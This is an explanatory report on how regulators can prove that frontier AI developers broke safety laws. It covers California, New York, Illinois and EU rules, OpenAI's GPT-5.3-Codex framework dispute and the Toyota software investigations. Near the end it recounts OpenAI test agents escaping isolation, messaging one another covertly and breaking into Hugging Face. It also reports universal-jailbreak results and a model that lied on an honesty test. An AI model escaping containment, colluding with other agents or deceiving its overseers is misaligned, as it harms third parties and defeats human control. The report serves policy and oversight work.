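# How regulators prove technical AI safety breaches without in-house technical expertise

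## What an enforcer has to prove

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each law sets its own threshold, but broadly a developer has to test its models, keep safeguards and tell the truth about both. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm, such as a filter on the model's answers or an isolated environment for risky tests. A developer makes most of its promises in its safety framework, a published document that states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold of danger. It also publishes a system card with each new model, describing that model's evaluations and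 safeguards.

An enforcer is a public body that can investigate a developer and seek or impose a penalty, such as a state attorney general or the European Commission. These bodies have many lawyers but seem to have few people who could read a training log. Nearly all the evidence of a breach is on the developer's machines. How much that matters depends on what the enforcer has to prove.

### A filter that was not running

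In an invented case, a developer releases a model on 1 March. The developer states in the system card that a filter checks every answer for instructions on making biological weapons, and its safety framework commits it to using such a filter for any model this capable. But the filter is off until 20 March for customers who use the model through the developer's programming interface, though nobody is harmed.

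To win, an attorney general would have to prove which version of the model was available, which safeguard was missing, what the developer had promised, what happened, and, for some charges, who knew.

The version can be hard to establish because one product name usually covers a series of builds. The system card may describe a build from January, while customers in March used a later one. The developer can then answer that the card was accurate about the model it described. "The filter" is also ambiguous. It could mean the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, a separate program that screens questions, or another that screens answers. If only the program that screens answers was off, the case may depend on the wording of a single sentence in the system card.

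The promise is easy to prove because it is public, but the enforcer needs the wording that applied on 1 March. California's frontier law, SB 53, gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, according to the unofficial text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). So the framework in force on a given day may not be the one on the website. To prove what happened between 1 and 20 March, the enforcer needs configuration records and traffic logs, which only the developer holds.

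Whether an enforcer has to prove what the developer's staff knew depends on the charge. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A false-statement charge could therefore fail if the team that wrote the system card had seen a dashboard that showed the filter as "on". The duty to comply with one's own framework has no such exception. An enforcer with a choice would probably charge a breach of that duty, to avoid having to prove anyone's state of mind, at least until the size of the penalty is argued.

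The enforcer also has to show that the law covers the defendant. SB 53's penalties reach only a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the year before. Nobody will dispute that the biggest companies qualify, but a newcomer's operation count could be contentious, and the newcomer holds that figure. The legislature seems to have seen this problem. It told the state's Department of Technology, which recommends updates to these definitions, to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify them. The law also leaves a gap for smaller developers, because its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer but its penalty section names only large ones.

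### Three kinds of technical fact

The filter case is about whether a safeguard existed and worked. Other cases will be about what a model can do or how the developer evaluated it. All of these are hard for an outsider to see, for different reasons.

An enforcer can at least still examine a model's capabilities if the developer has kept the model, but tests show only the minimum it can do. A model that fails to plan a cyberattack when asked plainly may succeed with better instructions, extra software tools or a hundred more attempts. Drawing out the full capability, which specialists call elicitation, takes time and access that outsiders rarely have. Outsiders also usually test the model with its safeguards on, and these can hide what it can do. So one solid success can refute a developer's claim that its model cannot do something, but a string of failures does little to prove it.

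Testing a model today can't show how its developer evaluated it in the past. Only records and the people involved can show whether the developer ran a test in January, which build it tested, how many attempts it made, and whether staff left out bad results. Little of this is public. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must also send summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, but these are exempt from public-records requests. Illinois also calls for the published summaries to be machine-readable, which should make claims easier to compare with one another, though not with the underlying test runs.

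A safeguard often sits in the software around the model, where engineers can switch a filter on or off in minutes, for one region or one group of customers. From the outside, a refusal looks much the same whether it came from a filter or from the model's own training, and a refusal in June doesn't show whether the filter was running on 1 March. The filter may also have been running all along but missed half of what it should have caught. To prove that, the enforcer needs a set of test cases and an agreed tolerable miss rate. The public has no access to safeguards inside the company, such as an isolated test environment or the monitoring of AI agents.

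Large developers in California must report "critical safety incidents", including cases where a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The definition excludes behaviour inside an evaluation designed to elicit it and requires that the episode demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. An enforcer who alleges a failure to report such an incident must therefore prove what the model did, what the developer was testing at the time, which control failed and how much more dangerous the model turned out to be.

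An enforcer also has to prove when the reporting deadline started to run. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so a developer that has not decided whether an odd episode was an incident can argue that it has discovered nothing yet. The New York and Illinois laws allow 72 hours, which can start once the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. That rule is better for an enforcer, who can prove which facts the staff learned without having to prove what they concluded.

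### The laws side by side

California's penalty section lists four breaches and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act lists the same four breaches as California's, with higher penalties for repeat offenders (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The enacted text adds a fifth breach, failing to have an independent audit (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

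The EU AI Act row follows the regulation's 2024 wording. The table uses California's Unfair Competition Law to represent ordinary consumer-protection law. The penalty figure for that law is the amount the state's attorney general seeks in his November 2026 suit against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

| Law | Who enforces it | What the enforcer must prove | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
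|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general, through a civil suit | A large frontier developer failed to publish or send a required document, made a materially false or misleading statement, failed to report an incident, or did not follow its own framework | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general, through a civil suit; a new state office for missing or false disclosure statements | The same four breaches as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | 1 January 2027 |
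| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general, through a civil suit; the state emergency agency for missing or false disclosure statements | The same four breaches, or the lack of an independent audit | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | The provider intentionally or negligently broke a duty (documentation for all models; for those with systemic risk also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity), or refused information or access to the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
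| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | $2,500 per violation | Already in force before the AI laws |

The state AI laws do not require the enforcer to prove that anyone was harmed, except in some incident-reporting cases. This helps the enforcer a lot in the filter case. But all three laws base the penalty amount on the severity of the violation, so the enforcer still faces the harder technical questions at the penalty stage. To get a penalty near the maximum, an attorney general who has proved that the filter was off will also have to show what the model could have told people in those 19 days.

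The $2,500 penalty applies to each violation, so 400 violations add up to $1 million. A popular product would reach that total quickly if a court counted every customer who relied on a false claim. New York has also widened its general consumer law. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* explains that the state's attorney general can now sue over "unfair" and "abusive" practices as well as deceptive ones. The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* lists the change as effective on 17 February 2026. Enforcers don't have to prove computing power or revenue under these general laws, so they can use them against developers that fall below the thresholds of the AI laws.

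### Duties of procedure and duties of outcome

Most entries in the table are duties of procedure, which require the developer to take specific steps, such as publishing a framework, following it, sending a summary, or reporting an incident on time. A duty of outcome requires the developer to avoid a result, typically an unreasonable risk of serious harm, whatever steps it took.

A breach of procedure is easier to prove because the enforcer only has to compare what the developer was required to do with what it did. For the missing filter, the framework sets out the requirement and the configuration record shows what the developer did. If the law only forbade unreasonable risk, the enforcer would have to show that the model could materially help someone make a weapon, that the remaining safeguards were too weak to stop it, and that a reasonable developer would have held the release back. Experts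 can disagree about each of these points. The industry also has no settled standard for how much risk is reasonable, so the court would largely have to create one.

Legislators have mostly backed away from outcome duties. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the article containing that ban with one that omits it. California's legislature wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but only in the findings of SB 53, which are not binding.

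This choice means that a developer can obey every procedural duty and still release something dangerous. The developer writes its own framework, and a vague framework is hard to breach. SB 53 requires only that the framework describe how the developer "approaches" topics such as thresholds and mitigations, while New York's text requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. If New York's new office and the courts take that wording seriously, the state's attorney general may have firmer promises to enforce, but this is untested.

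The line between procedure and outcome is also blurred, because some duties that look procedural require proof of technical facts. Under a ban on false statements, if a developer states that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, the enforcer can prove the statement false only by showing that the model can, which is one of the hardest technical facts to establish. The same problem arises when a developer promises in its framework to release a model only once the remaining risk is "acceptable". The easy cases are therefore only those procedural ones where the developer promised a specific, checkable act and records show whether it happened.

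The EU's rules fall between the two. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and document the work, but they must also assess and mitigate systemic risks. It is not yet clear whether the Commission will treat weak mitigation as a breach when the paperwork is in order.

### Burden and standard of proof

In a suit under any of the state laws, the attorney general is the plaintiff, so the state has the burden of proof. The developer does not have to prove that its filter was on, so the state loses if the logs have expired and no other evidence settles the question.

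The standard of proof is how convinced the judge or jury must be before a fact counts as proved. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ordinary civil standard, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, requires only that the fact be more likely true than not. The penalty sections of the three state AI laws do not set a standard, so the ordinary civil one should apply.

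A "more likely than not" standard of proof suits an enforcer with patchy technical evidence. Suppose it has a release checklist with no entry for a safety filter, some forty customer transcripts that the filter should have blocked, and a message in which an engineer asks why the filter is off. The developer can explain away each item by saying that someone forgot to fill in the checklist, that filters miss things, and that the engineer was looking at a test server. Taken together, the three items could still persuade a court that the filter was more likely off than on.

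Suppose a case has five independent elements, and the enforcer is 80% likely to be right on each. The chance that it is right on all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Courts generally apply the standard of proof to each element separately, so the enforcer would still win, a result that has bothered legal theorists for decades. In practice the elements are rarely independent, since one good configuration record can settle the version, the safeguard and the dates together.

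None of the three state laws specifies who must prove good faith under the good-faith exception. California's general rule is that each party must prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence. If a court treats good faith as a defence, the developer has to use its own records to show what its staff believed, but if the court treats bad faith as part of the claim, the state has to prove the staff's state of mind as an outsider. Who has the burden of proof could well decide close cases about false statements.

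In the EU, the Commission both investigates and decides. A developer can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, lower or raise it. The AI Act requires intent or negligence but defines no standard of proof. In competition cases, where the Commission has long had similar powers, it bears the burden of proof and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. The EU courts would probably start from the same rules in AI Act cases.

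### Who does the technical work

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. When it set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists. The number who could examine a model or its test records must be much smaller.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in late 2025 that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. By February 2026 he was building an AI accountability programme, he told Reuters in an interview summarised in EIN Presswire's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Mediafax's Romanian report on the same interview, *California înființează un departament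 de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, adds that the programme is meant to strengthen the office's own expertise. None of these accounts gives a headcount.

California has two AI specialists, but they work outside the attorney general's office. The California Council on Science and Technology's *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (2026) announced that AI science advisers had started in June at the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology. One of them, Michael Chen, came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, where he helped review a developer's own report on the risk of sabotage by its agents. An attorney general would need a similar skill. But the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and only the attorney general can sue. SB 53 allows the office to share the reports with other state agencies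 but does not require it to. Illinois avoids this gap because developers there must report incidents to both the emergency agency and the attorney general.

New York has also split the work. The new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, will write rules and review incident reports, and it must consider forwarding those reports to the attorney general. The RAISE Act doesn't specify how many staff the office will have. The office can impose penalties itself only over the disclosure statement that each large developer must file and any unpaid share of the office's costs, so a case over a missing filter would fall to the attorney general. The disclosure statement contains the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and someone without technical expertise could check most of it.

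## The developer's published promises and claims

The easiest way to prove a breach is to compare what a developer published with what it did. If a company promises in its safety framework to run a test before every release, then skips the test for one model, the enforcer doesn't have to find out how dangerous that model was. Anyone can collect the published promises for free, and courts usually accept a company's own statements as evidence against it.

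The enforcer first has to find the version of the promise that applied on the day of the alleged breach. It then works out what the promise means and what the developer did, and shows that the conduct did not match the promise.

In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after promising in its framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a standard test of honesty. The new model lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so no enforcer had to assess that answer, but a court would probably have asked why xAI hadn't written the exception into its framework. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises and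 wants stricter rules, so this is one side's account.

Finding out what the developer did can be harder. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and its score on one reasoning benchmark rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the old evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. An outsider can only infer this, but Google's deployment records would show which model Deep Think used.

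### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project soon claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by skipping safeguards that its own framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

A table in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), promises "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company makes large-scale internal use of a model that counts as "High" in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is misaligned here if it works against its developer's intentions, perhaps by deceiving staff, hiding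 its abilities or sabotaging research.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity. The company was more cautious in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. Because OpenAI itself had put the model at this level, the Midas Project didn't have to measure how well it could hack.

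OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring did not protect against harm in a way "that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment, which is close to conceding that it had not met the High standard.

The case depended on what the promise meant. In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had intended to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this,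 and that the company was confident it complied with SB 53.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The accusation appears to have had no public result. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. California's November suit against OpenAI includes a deception claim, but the incidents that IBTimes UK lists from the complaint do not include this release.

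### Two readings of one table

OpenAI's reading has some support in the table. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the High cybersecurity row, but in the column on risks. OpenAI describes two risks there: attackers could launch many more attacks, and a model with long-range autonomy could get around the company's own controls. The next column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a reader could match each safeguard to a risk and conclude that the misalignment safeguards apply only to autonomous models. The word "guidelines" also slightly supports OpenAI's reading.

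The other reading is simpler, because the safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. The column does limit the misalignment safeguards to "large-scale internal deployment", so the drafters knew how to add a condition there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him, and according to Gallagher the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. The simpler reading seems stronger, but an attorney general could not count on winning with it. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would help the state, but they also tend to read penalty laws narrowly, which would help OpenAI.

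If OpenAI's reading won, the enforcer would be back to measuring the model. It would have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February 2026, and the system card has evidence on both sides:

- The model passed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model still made progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
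- On the other hand, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a benchmark run by Irregular, a security company. In Irregular's other tests it sometimes gave up or asked for hints against instructions.

None of this settles whether the model was autonomous enough to trigger the safeguards, because OpenAI had no agreed threshold for autonomy. The company wrote that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had used proxies, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks.

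OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it assumed it was. It couldn't measure autonomy reliably either, but it relied on the proxies and on staff judgement to conclude that the safeguards weren't required. A developer could prevent this inconsistency with one sentence on what it will do when a test is inconclusive. Without that sentence, an enforcer who has to prove the model's autonomy will lose the case if the tests are poor, even though the developer chose them.

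"High standard" is also vague, as critics had noticed long before the dispute. In April 2025 the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the safeguards sections for generally not stating a level of assurance, saying the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

### Rewriting the standard

OpenAI presented its note as a clarification. If a court accepted that, the narrower meaning would have applied all along. If the note changed the promise instead, the state could argue that the old wording still governed the release. But a developer can call almost any weakening of a promise a clarification, and it usually holds the only records of what its drafters meant.

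On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under California's law (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. It is unclear which document had the legal role in February, and an enforcer would have to establish that before arguing about any table.

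The newer document contains far fewer specific duties for an enforcer to check. Its middle tier for cyber risk repeats most of the old definition of "High" but omits the attached list of safeguards. Its top tier repeats the old definition of "Critical", the highest level, almost word for word, but omits OpenAI's promise to halt development at that level. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" mitigations that reduce risk to "acceptable levels". The document calls most of its tiers for loss of control, the category closest to the February dispute, "exploratory" and adds that they "may evolve substantially". If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in June instead of February, the Midas Project could hardly have made the same accusation from the legal framework alone. An enforcer could still use the *Preparedness Framework* under consumer law, as a set of claims to the public.

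The old wording caused problems again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models seemed to have reached Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but pointed out that one version of the threshold requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". It was unclear whether the flaws in this attack would qualify. He also argued that OpenAI could no longer use its February defence, because these models had reportedly operated on their own for days.

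Even a clear finding of Critical might not have proved a breach. OpenAI promised to halt development only until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI decides what that standard is. To prove a breach, an enforcer would need to know what OpenAI had specified and when. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical. It had paused many Astra workloads, while some training and evaluations already met its new security requirements. OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*, but gave no date.

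### Claims without a reasonable basis

Developers also publish factual claims, such as an accuracy rate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can challenge these claims without testing the product to prove them false. Under its substantiation doctrine, a seller must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Buyers take such a claim to mean that the seller has evidence for it, so a claim without evidence misleads them even if it is true.

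The FTC therefore asks what evidence the company had when it made the claim. If the company had none, or the wrong kind, the FTC can win without proving how well the product works. It still has to show that the evidence was inadequate, which it can do largely from the company's own files. How much evidence the company needs depends on the claim, and a claim that could hurt people if false needs more.

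The FTC used this doctrine against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed the tool was over 98% accurate across all types of text from generative AI programs, according to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that independent testing showed 53% accuracy on general-purpose content.

The FTC also compared Workado's advertising with how the company had built the tool. Workado had told buyers that it trained the tool on sources including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to Inside Global Tech's (2025) summary of the complaint, it had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. An investigator can find this kind of mismatch in training records without testing the tool.

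The FTC called the 98% claim both false and unsubstantiated, according to the National Law Review. Charging both was sensible because Workado would still have had to produce its own tests even if it had found a flaw in the independent ones.

Workado settled, so no court weighed the evidence. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The FTC announced that Workado may not advertise the tool's accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". CyberScoop reported that Workado must also keep its test data and related documents, accept compliance monitoring and write to its customers about the settlement, and that it did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing. The duty to keep test data would make a second case much easier to prove.

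A text detector is easy to test because anyone can run it on documents of known origin and count the errors. Claims about the safety of a frontier model are much harder to test, so the doctrine would save an enforcer more work there. Specialists could need months to disprove a developer's claim that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, but an enforcer can request the evidence for that claim by letter. If the developer's only evidence was one quick test of an early build, it had no reasonable basis for the claim, even if the claim is true.

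It isn't clear that the FTC's substantiation doctrine covers system cards. The doctrine developed around advertising, and a developer could argue that a system card is a technical report. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements but doesn't mention substantiation. An attorney general could still borrow the FTC's reasoning and argue that a safety claim with no evidence behind it is misleading. The law's good-faith exception might not protect the developer, since it is hard to call a claim reasonable if nobody checked it.

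A developer has a better defence if it words its claims carefully. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had long-range autonomy, and it disclosed that its tests were only proxies. The first statement is about OpenAI's evidence, so it could be true even if the model were highly autonomous. To prove it false, an enforcer would have to find a message or test result showing that OpenAI had such evidence.

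### Opinions and promises about the future

American law generally treats a statement of opinion as false only if the speaker didn't hold it, or made it misleading by leaving out facts. Safety documents contain many opinions. In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that it believed the risk from undiscovered "universal jailbreaks" was "sufficiently minimized". A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any forbidden subject. One reason OpenAI gave was that these jailbreaks would be challenging to find.

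An enforcer could attack that reason with facts from the system card. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. Given up to 200 attempts per request, it worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI's hired testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours. But OpenAI published these results alongside its opinion, so an enforcer would struggle to argue that the company had hidden anything. OpenAI also gave other reasons for its opinion, such as its ability to detect users who succeed. A court would probably treat the opinion as a debatable judgement rather than a false statement.

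If a developer promises to build a safeguard and then doesn't, the promise was a false statement only if the developer never meant to keep it. Because intentions change, an enforcer would need internal messages from that time to prove what the developer intended when it made the promise. SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, regardless of intent. That duty doesn't cover promises made in blog posts or interviews, so developers have a reason to keep their firmest commitments out of their frameworks.

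### The incentive to publish less

The more precise a developer's commitments are, the easier it is to catch the developer breaking them. According to Gallagher, Anthropic reacted to SB 53 much as OpenAI later did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained detailed commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will add safeguard Y or pause". Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it. That document defines risk tiers but includes no binding mitigations for them. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the commitment to pause from the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which is voluntary.

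Precise promises can distort testing as well. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But if a promise applies only above a threshold, a developer can avoid the duty by finding that its model is below it. An enforcer who reads only the published result won't see how the developer reached that finding.

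Supporters of the new laws can reply that publication is now mandatory. A large developer can't stop others from comparing its conduct with its promises by staying silent or lying, since either is a breach. A developer that weakens its framework has to do so publicly. OpenAI, for example, commits in its newer framework to a public changelog explaining material changes. Enforcers and journalists can then ask why a safeguard was removed, and they can still judge past conduct against the version that applied at the time.

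This works well against silence and lies, but less well against vagueness, because the developer still decides how much to commit to and can promise "appropriate" mitigations without lying. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, sees this flexibility as arguably a strength, since the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write the best standards into law. Gallagher responds that someone other than the developer should write the standards, as in American accounting, where an independent board sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. An enforcer could then compare a developer's conduct with a fixed text, but no such independent board exists yet for frontier AI.

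## Outside experts who reconstruct an incident

Published documents show what a developer promised, but after an accident an enforcer also has to establish what happened. An agency without technical staff can borrow experts from another part of government or use the work of experts someone else brought in. American regulators borrowed experts in 2010 to examine Toyota's cars. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the main outside account came from researchers OpenAI had invited.

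### NASA and the Toyota software

In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States because their accelerator pedals could stick or catch on a floor mat. At hearings in February 2010, members of Congress asked whether faulty electronics or software might also be making the cars speed up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had few people who could answer that, so in March it enlisted NASA engineers at taxpayers' expense.

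During the ten-month study, NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019). Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software* reports that the team had 30 engineers. They ran the code through three programs that search for common programming mistakes, checked its logic with formal models and simulated its algorithms. They also tested mechanical parts and, with NHTSA's engineers, bombarded whole cars with electromagnetic radiation to see whether it could cause a malfunction.

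NASA found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed incidents. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, went further, announcing that "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NASA's principal engineer on the study said only that the team had found no evidence of an electronic cause. Crimson Reason's *NHTSA-NASA Study of Unintended Acceleration in Toyota Vehicles* (2011) quotes a passage in which the team wrote that no single analysis technique could reliably catch every weakness in software.

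NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) presented its findings in 177 pages. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, still complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

In 2010 Toyota paid $48.8 million in NHTSA penalties over the timing of several recalls, not over software. Carmakers must tell the agency about a safety defect within five business days of determining that it exists, and NHTSA accused Toyota of waiting more than four months to report the sticking pedals. To prove that kind of breach, the agency needed dates and correspondence, and it had collected all the money before NASA finished reading the code.

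### A jury hears a different answer

The software question came up again in October 2013, when an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*. In 2007, a 76-year-old driver left a freeway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. She was seriously injured and her passenger died. Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal, and the car had no recorder that could show which one she pressed, according to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013).

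The plaintiffs hired two software experts, Michael Barr and Philip Koopman. Barr read Toyota's source code and wrote an 800-page report. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) put his review at more than 20 months, while Middleboro Review gave about 15 months and 2,000 hours. Either way, he had longer than NASA did.

Barr said that his team had started from NASA's work, then read more code for more vehicles and spent more months of labour on it. In remarks published in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he said the team had also done work that NASA had not had time for. It examined the inner workings of the operating system and the code of a second processor that monitored the main one. It also worked out how much memory the software could need in the worst case, ran parts of the software in a simulator, and tested real Camrys to link the defects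 to a loss of throttle control. He concluded that a software malfunction could open the throttle without any action by the driver and that no fail-safe would reliably detect it.

The jury found the software defective and held Toyota responsible for the crash. *Toyota's Killer Firmware*, a post by Smerta on the technology site Slashdot, described the case as the first in which a jury heard about software defects found by a plaintiff's experts.

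### Why the two reviews differed

Barr had more time and looked in places NASA had not reached, which explains part of the difference. NASA was also looking for an electronic fault that could explain dangerous incidents reported across the country, while the jurors only had to decide whether software had more likely than not caused one crash. The jurors also had evidence from outside the code. Koopman (2014) notes in his slides on the case that the car left 150 feet of skid marks, which implied the throttle was open while the driver was braking.

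Toyota's conduct probably mattered too. According to Safety Research & Strategies, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers talked to the jurors after the verdict and was convinced that they were ready to punish the company for a cover-up. This is a winning lawyer's impression, but it is consistent with the experts' criticism of both Toyota's code and how the company developed its software.

The verdict did not settle the technical dispute. Without a recorder, nobody could show directly that the malfunction Barr described had occurred in that car. A software specialist who studied the trial materials argued in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) that the theory put to the jury did not withstand technical scrutiny. He disclosed that several carmakers had hired his company since his review.

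An enforcer that borrows a team of experts for ten months learns only what the team can find in that time. If the team finds nothing, the company will cite that result in later cases. The enforcer can make the result less misleading by having the experts list what they did not examine. In Toyota's case, the list would have included the monitoring processor and the operating system, and a later investigator could have started there.

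The government seems to have recognised that it lacked expertise and data. The transportation department asked the National Academy of Sciences to advise NHTSA on how to regulate and investigate vehicle electronics, and NHTSA considered requiring event data recorders in all passenger vehicles. A recorder could have shown the *Bookout* jury whether the driver was braking. OpenAI had something close to a recorder in 2026, because it kept transcripts of its agents' actions and written reasoning.

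### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted a series of hacking tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and on an unreleased research model. The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, meaning copies of a model that act on their own over many steps. Each was meant to work alone and without internet access.

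About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of the production processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, after an alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's internal systems. It disclosed the link publicly the next day.

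### Six days at OpenAI's offices

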